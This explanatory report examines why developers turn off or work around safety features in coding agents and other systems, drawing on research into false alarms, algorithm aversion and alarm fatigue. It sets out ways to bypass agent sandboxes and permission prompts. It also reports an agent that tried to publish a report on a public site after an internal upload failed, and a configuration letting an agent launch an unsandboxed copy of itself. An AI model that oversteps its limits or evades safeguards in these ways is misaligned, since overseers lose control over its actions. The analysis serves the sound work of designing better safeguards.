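# Why developers and deployers abandon AI safety features after a costly failure

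## What is a safety feature, and what does abandoning it look like?

A safety feature is a part of an AI product meant to prevent harm. Some stop an AI system before it acts, for example to ask the user's permission to delete a file. Others block dangerous requests or keep a record that someone can inspect later. People who build with AI products can turn many of these features off, and often do. They also work around features they can't turn off, and some switch to another product. One possible explanation is that a single false alarm or failure can drive a person away if it does enough damage. Another is that many small interruptions wear people down. A designer needs to know which is right, because making rare failures less damaging takes different work from making daily interruptions less frequent.

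Three parties can be responsible for a safety feature. The developer is the person who builds with an AI system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the provider is the company that supplies the model. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, supplies the Codex coding agent to customers and also runs it on its own employees' machines.

### The main kinds of feature, and who can switch them off

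The clearest examples come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Besides Codex, the best known is Anthropic's Claude Code.

A **permission prompt** stops the agent and asks the developer whether it may continue. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. For example, a developer who has asked for a new software library sees the installation command and can approve or reject it before it runs. A developer can turn off the prompts by starting a session in bypassPermissions mode. A warning appears the first time, but later sessions skip it once the developer has accepted responsibility. An administrator at the deploying organisation can disable the mode for everyone. Anthropic notes that developers can also disable it in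 their own settings files, but they can later delete that setting.

A **sandbox** limits what the agent can reach. By default, the operating system lets Codex write only in the current project folder and blocks network access, so an attempt to overwrite a file elsewhere on the disk fails even if nobody is watching. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats the sandbox and the prompts as separate layers. A developer can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, or remove both with one command-line flag (alias `--yolo`). Administrators can forbid that flag through requirements that users cannot override. But according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex runs without an organisation's cloud-managed requirements if it cannot fetch them and has no valid saved copy.

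A **safety classifier** is an automated model that judges whether a request, an output or an action may go ahead. Some classifiers review an agent's actions so that a person doesn't have to answer a prompt for each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier may let some risky actions through and occasionally block harmless ones. A developer can leave auto mode with a keystroke, which brings back the manual prompts, and an administrator can disable it for the organisation.

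Other classifiers filter what a user asks and what the model answers, and the developer has much less control over them. Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 run automated checks on every request, and a question about virology or drug design may go to a less capable Opus model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how to turn off the automatic fallback, but the check still runs, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. Only Anthropic can remove the check, and it has done so in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, who receive the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.

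Control over a safety feature can also be split between a platform provider and its customers. Microsoft's Foundry platform, on which organisations build with AI models, by default filters violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content at medium severity and above. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older version of the platform's portal, any customer can set the filter to block only high-severity content, but turning it off requires Microsoft's approval.

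**Monitoring** records what a system did so that people can find harm and respond to it, but it does not have to block anything. OpenAI (2026) described how it monitors Codex on its own staff's machines. When a security alert flags unusual behaviour by the agent, a second AI system reviews the original request, the approval decisions and the results, then passes its analysis to the security team. Codex does not export such logs until a developer enables export in a personal configuration file or an administrator enables it for the whole organisation. Missing logs therefore do not prove that anyone abandoned monitoring, because export may never have been enabled.

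### False alarms, misses and precision

A feature that sorts actions into safe and dangerous can flag or block something harmless, which is a false alarm (false positive), or let something harmful through, which is a miss (false negative). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the feature flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. These two measures are easy to confuse, and a feature can do very well on one and poorly on the other.

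Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The feature catches 9 of those 10 and flags 0.4% of the harmless actions.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,950 | 9,990 |
| All actions | about 49 | about 9,951 | 10,000 |

Precision is 9 divided by 49, or about 18%. About four in five alarms are false, although the feature treats 99.6% of harmless actions correctly. The cause is the low base rate, meaning that dangerous actions are rare. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so false alarms on just 0.4% of them produce 40 errors, compared with 9 correct alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous and the feature performed equally well, precision would rise to about 69%. With only 10 dangerous actions, the designer would have to cut the false-positive rate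 from 0.4% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

For a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a working day, this comes to roughly one alarm a day over ten weeks. About 40 of those alarms waste the developer's time. The developer may never notice the damage from the single miss, or may notice it without connecting it to the feature.

Permission prompts have far lower precision than this, because they appear whenever an action crosses a fixed boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, all but 720 of which stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted someone. An automated reviewer handled them instead and denied 7, after which the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to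 ask the user in 3. The snapshot doesn't show how many denials were correct. If all of them were, and the reviewer missed nothing, 713 of the 720 prompts would have concerned harmless actions, and the precision of a prompt as an alarm would be about 1%.

### Forms of abandonment

Abandonment here means ending a feature's protection by any means, including switching it off. The obvious way to measure it is with a settings log, which records which features each user has on or off. The table lists the forms of abandonment and what such a log would contain for each.

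| Form | Example | What a settings log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | A developer makes bypassPermissions the default for every session | The feature is off |
| Bypass | The agent's command is blocked, so the developer runs it by hand | The feature is on |
| Broad exemption | A rule approves every command that begins with "python" | The feature is on, with one exception |
| Approval without reading | A developer answers yes to each prompt unread | The feature is on |
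| Loosened threshold | A filter that blocked medium-severity content now blocks only high-severity content | The feature is on; the change appears only if the log keeps the threshold value |
| Moving to another product | A developer takes the work to a different provider's agent | The entries stop |

The broad exemption, which approves every command that starts with "python", looks modest but permits nearly everything. Python is a general programming language, so these commands can delete files, send data over the network or launch other programs. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written this rule. They also found a configuration file that always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its sandbox and prompts removed.

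Approval without reading is even harder to detect, because a high approval rate doesn't show that someone has stopped paying attention. If about 1% of prompts concern something dangerous, a person who reads every one carefully will still approve about 99% of them. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code is therefore compatible with careful reading as well as with approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts unread because there are so many. To tell them apart, a researcher has to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it.

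More detailed logs close some of these gaps. OpenAI describes logs that, when an organisation enables them, record the sandbox and approval policy at the start of each conversation, and whether each approval came from the configuration or from the user. They do not record whether the user read the approval prompt. OpenAI also explains that administrators can distribute default settings for Codex. Users may change these settings during a session, and the defaults return at the next launch, so a log that samples settings only at launch would miss the changes. Microsoft similarly allows a developer to specify a different filter configuration in a single request, which overrides the one attached to the deployed model.

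A settings log can also overcount abandonment. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can switch off the Codex sandbox inside a container, an isolated environment that can serve as the security boundary instead. The log then shows the sandbox as off, though much of the protection remains. Likewise, someone who replaces permission prompts with a classifier has swapped one safety feature for another, which isn't abandonment.

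### Misuse and disuse

Psychologists studied such behaviour in cockpits and control rooms long before coding agents existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Operators who misuse automation fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of those alarms to designers who had balanced false alarms against misses without considering the base rate. The worked example above shows how a designer can make this mistake even when every error rate on the specification sheet looks good.

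Most abandonment of safety features counts as disuse under this scheme. Approving a prompt without reading it counts as both disuse and over-reliance, because the developer underuses the prompt and relies too much on the agent behind it. Someone who studies trust in coding agents will therefore classify the behaviour as too much trust, while someone who studies alarms will classify the same behaviour as too little.

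The word "disuse", unlike "abandonment", also implies a mistake. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter on how people choose between automated and manual control, describes disuse as the result of an inappropriate choice, for instance when an operator misjudges how useful each option is. A developer who drops a feature that constantly blocks ordinary work and catches almost nothing may have judged its usefulness correctly, so the number of abandonments alone does not show how many were mistakes.

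### One costly failure or many small costs

According to the single-failure hypothesis, one costly failure is enough to make people abandon a safety feature. A costly failure is a false alarm, miss or malfunction whose consequences the user notices and attributes to the feature. Both conditions matter, since a miss that nobody discovers cannot change anyone's mind. According to the accumulated-friction hypothesis, people abandon a feature because many small problems add up, even though none would have been enough alone.

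The 40 false alarms in the worked example can illustrate either the single-failure hypothesis or the accumulated-friction hypothesis. Suppose 39 of them take half a minute each to dismiss, less than 20 minutes in total, and the other halts an overnight run, losing the developer eight hours. If the developer then switches the feature off, the single-failure hypothesis attributes the decision to the lost night. The accumulated-friction hypothesis predicts that this developer would have switched it off eventually anyway, and that colleagues who saw only the small alarms will do the same.

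If single failures drive abandonment, it should cluster in the hours or days after a costly failure, and users who never had one should mostly keep the feature. If friction drives it, abandonment should rise with the number of interruptions, even among users who never had a costly failure.

Providers tend to attribute abandonment to friction. Trębacz and colleagues attribute the switch to full access, the over-broad rules and the approvals given without understanding to frustration with constant requests. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although no command had done any harm in between. But both companies published these accounts to explain products that reduce prompting, and neither tried to measure the effect of a single failure. The test also recorded lapses of attention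 rather than decisions to abandon a feature, and the testers were not working on their own projects.

The two hypotheses are difficult to separate in practice because a feature with many false alarms causes more friction and also has more chances to cause a serious loss. A developer might put up with prompts for months and then abandon the feature when one ruins a night's work, which fits both hypotheses. An informative comparison would expose new users and users who have put up with months of false alarms to the same failure. The failure was sufficient on its own if new users leave as readily as the others, but not if only the longtime users leave.

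## How much trust does one visible error cost?

The best-known support for the single-failure hypothesis comes from five forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants could bet money on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better forecaster. Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than the alternative. The result seems to be a warning to designers of safety classifiers, which also err in front of their users, but it doesn't show the effect of a single error because the participants had seen far more than one.

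### Betting against a better forecaster

In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They received application data on real former students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each student's class rank on a measure of success that combined grades, classmates' respect and later career. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same data.

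The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each compared with the student's true percentile. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true percentiles. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

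Study 3b used the same four groups with 1,036 people online, who ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. There were 10 practice forecasts, and the choice applied to one paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. *An example data analysis*, a tutorial, used the original data to recalculate how many people chose the model in Study 1, and *Reproducing the original findings*, another tutorial, did the same for Study 3b.

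| Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model perform reduced the share of participants who chose it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly change their choices. More participants should have chosen the model, because it forecast more accurately than they did. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, the model was off by an average of 23 percentiles in Study 1, compared with 27 for the participants. In Study 3b, its error was about half theirs.

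The other three studies had similar results. In Study 4, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and those who had watched the model still avoided it more than those who had not. In Study 2, everyone saw both sets of forecasts, and the aversion appeared under every payment rule tested. Study 3a was a smaller version of Study 3b with a similar result. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than participants who had never watched it, although the difference in Study 3a could have been due to chance.

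None of the five studies measures the effect of a single error. The model's average bonus in Study 1 would have been $1.78 out of a possible $10, so its forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth for fewer than two students in ten. At that rate, someone who watched 15 forecasts saw about 12 miss by more than that. The drop from 64% to 24% could have come from the first miss or built up over all 12, and a researcher could only tell by varying how many forecasts each group saw. Participants also lost no money from these errors, because the practice forecasts carried no bonus or penalty.

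Part of the lost confidence was also justified. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had watched the model expected about 15, which was closer to the true figure of 6 but still too high. Yet they were more likely to make the wrong bet. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to an asymmetry: seeing errors consistently lowered people's confidence in the model but mostly did not lower their confidence in human forecasters. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer a reason. In seven preregistered studies, they found that people avoid algorithms that err partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes.

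### When people prefer the algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm err often favour its advice over advice from people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice but told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice and could then revise their guess. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought people had, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The gap was about the same size when participants predicted romantic attraction.

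Logg and colleagues also reran the control condition of the airline study, in which nobody had seen either forecaster perform. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant's forecast, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and their own forecast. So people start with considerable trust in an algorithm, and some of what looks like aversion is overconfidence in their own judgement. This fits the 2015 results, where a majority of the control group chose the model in both studies shown in the table.

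Developers may start with less trust because they know their own code. In another of these experiments, 70 national security professionals discounted advice from any source and gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Aversion also depends on how large the error is and what people compare it with. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), a summary of experiments from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that aversion disappears as the AI's error becomes smaller or the human forecaster's becomes larger. An AI that performs worse than people expected puts them off only if its error is also larger than the one they would expect from a human. A later abstract of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* adds that participants did not abandon the AI when they learned that it had made the same error as the human.

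That last result is hard to reconcile with Study 1, where people abandoned a model that had beaten them. The difference may be due to how participants learned about accuracy. The MIT participants were given a direct cue about each forecaster's error. The 2015 participants had to work out who was better from 15 separate results. Afterwards they rated the model and themselves about equally, although the model had usually won. If this explanation is right, people respond sensibly when they can see a track record but are poor at compiling one from a series of individual mistakes.

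### Trust after the first error

Experiments that follow people from one task to the next come closer to measuring how much trust people lose after a single error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 undergraduates answered science and logic questions and then discussed five of them with an AI advisor, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired. For the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the advisor to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and learned whether it was right.

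The researchers counted how often the advisor changed a student's mind when the two disagreed. The always-wrong advisor succeeded 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, after three errors. The half-right advisor had made one or two errors by then, and its rate had fallen from 77% to 54%. The always-right advisor's rate had risen from 80% to 95%. The half-right advisor's 23-point fall suggests that a single error can matter a lot, but each of these percentages is based on only about 20 people.

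After four errors out of four, the always-wrong advisor still changed the student's mind 61% of the time in the fifth conversation, for which the researchers had saved a question the student felt unsure about. This shows that people will still follow an advisor they have watched fail repeatedly when they have little confidence in their own answer. Because of that choice of question, the higher rate doesn't show that trust had recovered.

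People became warier of bad advice only when they learned it was wrong. Jones and colleagues report that, across their experiments, people who received feedback followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, people followed helpful advisors 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%.

The effect appears smaller in a much larger data set. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, 2026), participants estimated a probability, received an AI recommendation and could revise their estimate. One analysis examined cases in which the participant was at least 90% sure of one answer, the AI recommended the other, and the participant barely changed their estimate, so the AI must have seemed obviously wrong. There were 3,122 such cases, about 5% of the observations. On the next task, participants revised their estimates less.

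Much of that decline disappeared after adjusting for other differences. Sceptical people dismiss the AI more often and also revise less in general, so a simple comparison can make them look discouraged by an error when they were sceptical all along. After adjustment for differences between participants, between rounds and in how far the recommendation was from the initial estimate, people were only 0.7 percentage points less likely to revise at all, which could have been chance. Their average movement towards the recommendation also fell by 0.7 points, a statistically significant decline. However, these were errors only in the participant's opinion, and the AI may sometimes have been right. An error could have a larger effect if it had bad consequences for the user or if feedback confirmed it.

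Other work suggests that the loss of trust depends on an error's consequences. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally rose as people watched a system perform accurately. When someone relied on the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped on the next task and their own error rose. The analysis was exploratory, but this situation is close to a costly failure.

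Trust can also return without an apology, an explanation or any other attempt to repair it. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants rated a robot designed to help people bathe at three points in a session. Their ratings of its reliability and technical competence fell when it first made errors. By the third point, both ratings had almost returned to their starting levels, although the robot was still making mistakes. It is unclear why, but people may have got used to the errors or decided they were not serious.

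### Early and late errors

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how a single false alarm affects trust. They asked 364 people to imagine working with an AI system that flagged either security threats for the military or images harmful to children on social media. Each person saw 14 images. Depending on the group, the system wrongly flagged a harmless image at the beginning, at the end, at a random point or not at all. An earlier group of 117 people had rated how severe each possible mistake would be. After the last image, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

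Average trust fell to 2.72 after a severe mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a mild one. In the military scenario, people who saw a severe mistake at the end rated their trust 0.85 points lower than people who saw no mistake. For one participant, thirteen correct decisions did not make up for the mistake: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

In the social media scenario, the same comparison gave a difference of 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people forgive errors when the stakes are lower. But each of the study's 16 groups had only about 23 people, so it could easily have missed a real drop of that size. The choice of scenario also had no significant effect in the overall analysis, so the evidence that late, severe errors damage trust is stronger than the evidence that they do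 so only in military settings.

Other research reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. Indiana University's project summary *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports, without giving figures, that people lose more trust when an AI errs early in a session, even if it is accurate afterwards, and generally forgive later errors. Robot experiments that Freel and colleagues reviewed also produced conflicting results. In one, failures at the end of a task did the most damage, while in another, severe errors at the start did.

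Some of this disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. Freel and colleagues asked for a single rating at the end, when a late error was seconds old but an early one had been followed by 13 correct decisions. Their design can't show whether a late error does more lasting damage or people just hadn't had time to get over it. An early error could lower trust more over the whole session and still leave a higher rating at the end. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure trust after every decision and continue for equally long after early and late errors.

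### Stated trust and behaviour

Ratings like these measure what people say about a system, not whether they abandon it, and they can understate or overstate abandonment. In Study 1 of the 2015 experiments, people who had watched the model forecast rated their confidence in it only about half a point lower on a five-point scale, but the share betting on it was 40 percentage points lower. Participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, so a small shift in confidence was enough to change many people's choice.

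The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment did the reverse. In the final conversation they followed the always-wrong advisor more than half the time, yet in a survey afterwards they rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7 and correctly reported that it was often wrong. The advisor had argued for its advice during the conversation, and the students could not permanently dismiss it.

A developer can face either kind of decision. Switching off a classifier is a single choice that covers every later action, like the bet in Study 1, so a slight loss of confidence could be enough to cause it. Answering a permission prompt is a separate decision each time, like the conversations with the advisor, and someone with little faith in an agent may still approve its next command. A survey that found developers trusted a safety feature slightly less after a failure would therefore be weak evidence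 of how many had turned it off.

### From forecasts to safety features

The 2015 experiments probably overstate abandonment because every participant had to choose between the model and a person, with neither set as the default. Safety features are often on by default, so a developer who loses some confidence in one but does nothing will keep it. Freel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. People might do this if they had no better way to monitor the engine.

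But false alarms may be harder to forgive than forecasting errors. The MIT results suggest that people abandon an AI when its error is larger than the one they would expect from a human. A developer who sees a classifier block an obviously harmless command knows they would have approved it, so on that command their own review looks perfect, even if the classifier would do better over a month of work. The developer also finds out immediately that the classifier was wrong, and Jones and colleagues found that reliance fell when people got this kind of feedback. The developer may also have no way to adjust the classifier's decision, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

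The losses in these experiments were also smaller than a night's work lost to a blocked command. Participants in the 2015 experiments had a few dollars of bonus money at stake, and those who rated the image classifier lost nothing when it erred. The drop in trust after a decision backfired suggests that real losses would have a stronger effect, but these experiments can't show how much stronger.

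The finding that trust recovers may be the one that applies least well to developers and deployers. Participants rated the bathing robot more highly again after further experience with it, and people who saw the image classifier fail on the first image then saw it succeed 13 times. Neither group had a way to leave. A developer can switch a feature off within minutes of a failure, while trust is at its lowest, and never see the correct decisions that might have restored it, so even a brief loss of trust could lead to permanent abandonment. An experiment to measure that risk would have to let people switch the feature off right after its first error, then count how many did and how many later turned it back on.

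## Do false alarms and missed dangers drive people away differently?

The experiments on algorithm aversion measured how far forecasts were from the true value, but an alarm can be wrong in two ways, by going off when there is no danger or by missing a real one. Designers can usually trade one error for the other, because a more sensitive safety classifier misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. If people abandon a feature mainly because of false alarms, making it more sensitive could end up protecting them less.

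### Compliance and reliance

Research on false alarms and missed dangers builds on the distinction between compliance and reliance that Meyer drew in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, while reliance means not acting, or not checking, when it is silent. A developer using a coding agent would be complying if they stopped to examine a command that the classifier flagged, and relying if they left the agent to work alone because the classifier had flagged nothing.

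In principle, each type of error should damage only one of these responses. False alarms lower an alarm's precision, so people have reason to respond slowly or not at all when it sounds, but they can trust its silence as much as before. Misses make the silence less trustworthy, so people should check for danger themselves, but they have no new reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds. A developer annoyed by false alarms would then take warnings less seriously but still feel safe leaving the agent alone when there are no warnings.

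Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this prediction on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for readings outside a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. One group worked without help, and the other three each had an aid that spoke aloud when it detected a failure. A real failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One aid was always right. The other two were right in 60% of the trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

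| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Response time after a correct alarm | Response time, all failures | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The detection score is a standard measure of how well someone tells real failures from normal readings, and a higher score is better.

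Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures it missed. When the aid did sound an alarm, they responded as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

False alarms damaged students' responses to both the aid's alarms and its silence. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with a perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also stopped relying on the aid's silence, although this aid never missed a failure. The evidence is their tracking error on the joystick task, which averaged 243 in the seconds before any alarm or failure, when they could safely have ignored the gauge. Students with a perfect aid or none averaged 131 or less. The miss-prone group averaged 182, but the difference between that group and the false-alarm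 group could have been due to chance.

Overall, students detected failures more slowly and less accurately with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid. The miss-prone aid made no significant difference to speed or accuracy.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might make people distrust an aid's silence. People notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could convince them that the aid is generally unreliable. The false-alarm-prone aid also interrupted students 72 times, compared with 40 for the perfect aid, and the interruptions alone could have disrupted their tracking. Or students may have been checking the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, although their slow responses are evidence against this.

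Each group had only eight students, and other experiments have produced conflicting results about which error does more harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that false alerts lowered compliance among student pilots, but that systems prone to misses appeared more harmful overall. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are worse than misses in general.

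### The cry-wolf effect

In 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms stop taking true ones seriously. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995 that such people may respond later or ignore the alarm. The effect would explain why testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer planted commands after 50 prompts, but so would tiredness.

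Air traffic control is a good place to test, outside the laboratory, whether false alarms teach people to ignore alerts. Controllers receive conflict alerts when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together, and many of these alerts are false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data from around 497 alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false. If controllers were learning to ignore alerts, those at facilities with more false alerts should have missed more of the true ones or responded later. They did neither, and aircraft did not come too close together more often at those facilities.

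Controllers and students likely behaved differently because the controllers were already watching the aircraft. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often responded before the alert sounded, so they learned little from a true alert and could easily dismiss a false one. The students had to interrupt another task to read a difficult gauge. The stakes also differed, since controllers risk a collision if they ignore a true alert, while the students risked part of a bonus. The precision of the alarms can't explain the difference in behavior, because about 53% of the controllers' alerts were correct, almost the same as the 56% for the students' false-alarm-prone aid.

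A developer who watches each command is like the controller, while one who returns from lunch to find the agent blocked is more like the student. The second developer has to work out what the agent was doing before they can tell whether the alarm was false. This suggests that false alarms do more damage when the user has little other information, which is also when the feature is most useful.

The air traffic study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it measured how controllers responded to alerts rather than whether they would have switched them off. False alerts may also be much more common elsewhere. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic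 controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reported that expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system to be false. A controller there could ignore every alert and be right more than 99% of the time, so the tolerance that Wickens and colleagues found when 47% of alerts were false may not extend that far.

### How reliable does an aid need to be?

Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) and estimated that an unreliable aid becomes worse than none when it is right less than about 70% of the time. This figure is rough. A similar analysis for the US aviation authority gave 65%, with a wide confidence interval because results varied so much between studies.

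The threshold is also the same for every type of error. Both imperfect aids in the student experiment were right 60% of the time, which is below the threshold, but only the one prone to false alarms made people worse at detecting failures than they were without help.

For AI safety features, the larger problem is the base rate. Failures occurred in half of the students' trials, whereas dangerous actions by a coding agent are rare. The classifier in the earlier worked example was far above the threshold, yet most of its alarms were false. A classifier that never flagged anything would have been right 99.9% of the time. A provider therefore can't tell from the threshold whether users will find the alarms worth answering.

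### Smoke alarms that people disconnect

The students could not switch off their aid, so their experiment shows how false alarms change attention but not whether they lead to abandonment. Smoke alarms provide better evidence of abandonment because anyone can take out the battery. Two common types also differ in how often they give false alarms. Ionization alarms are sensitive to the small particles that flames and cooking produce. Photoelectric alarms detect smoke with light and respond better to smouldering fires.

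Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008) installed either ionization or photoelectric smoke alarms in 761 low- to middle-income households in Washington state (*Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*). After nine months, 20% of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. At 15 months, ionization alarms were 2.7 times as likely to have stopped working or disappeared (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.1). The most common cause was a disconnected or missing battery. Residents most often said they had disconnected the battery because of nuisance alarms, many of them from cooking, according to a university account of the trial (Tormey, 2008, *Not all smoke alarms created equal*).

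The researchers assigned the alarms at random, so differences between households are unlikely to explain the result. This makes the study some of the best evidence that a feature's false alarms cause people to abandon it. Each false alarm was also a minor nuisance, since a resident who burns toast loses about a minute and the noise may wake a baby.

But most people who experience a nuisance alarm keep the device. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, ran a similar trial in rural Iowa and tested the alarm nearest the stove in 628 homes. After 42 months, 80% of ionization alarms and 86% of photoelectric alarms still worked. A report of at least one nuisance alarm in the past year was associated with roughly half the odds that an alarm worked. If 85% of alarms without such a report worked, halving the odds would leave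 about 74% working.

The 12-month results count even more against the idea that one nuisance alarm is enough to make people give up on an alarm. By then, 124 households had reported a nuisance alarm, but only 36 alarms had stopped working for any reason. Even if all 36 were in households that had reported nuisance alarms, at least 88 of the 124 still had a working alarm. Ionization alarms had caused nuisance alarms in about twice as many homes as photoelectric alarms, but nearly the same share still worked (93.5% of ionization alarms and 94.6% of photoelectric alarms). A clear gap between the two types appeared only at the later visit, which is more consistent with frustration building up over time than with people giving up after a single failure.

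This comparison is only suggestive. Yang and colleagues recorded whether a household had any nuisance alarms, not how many, so they could not test whether later ones had a larger effect than the first. Residents also knew when the researcher was coming and could have put a battery back. Some of the broken alarms were neglected rather than abandoned, since alarms with long-lasting lithium batteries were 7.9 percentage points more likely to work at 42 months, a slightly larger difference than the one between sensor types.

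### Car warnings that drivers switch off

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by car insurers, checked 184 Hondas at two Virginia dealerships. Each car had a forward collision warning, which sounds when the car is about to hit something ahead, and a lane departure warning, which sounds when the car crosses a lane marking without a turn signal. Only one car had the collision warning off, but two-thirds had the lane warning off, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported.

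Later counts included more cars. The lane systems in these cars kept their last setting when the driver restarted the car, so researchers could see whether drivers had left them on.

| Vehicles checked | Lane system on | Front crash system on |
|---|---|---|
| 983 from nine manufacturers, 2016 | 51% | 93% |
| 2,384 from six manufacturers, 2023 | 87% | 96% |

*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) gives the 2016 lane figure, and IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) gives the 2023 figures. The last column doesn't include every vehicle. In 2023, researchers recorded front crash settings on only 293 vehicles, largely because many newer cars don't let drivers turn the system off permanently.

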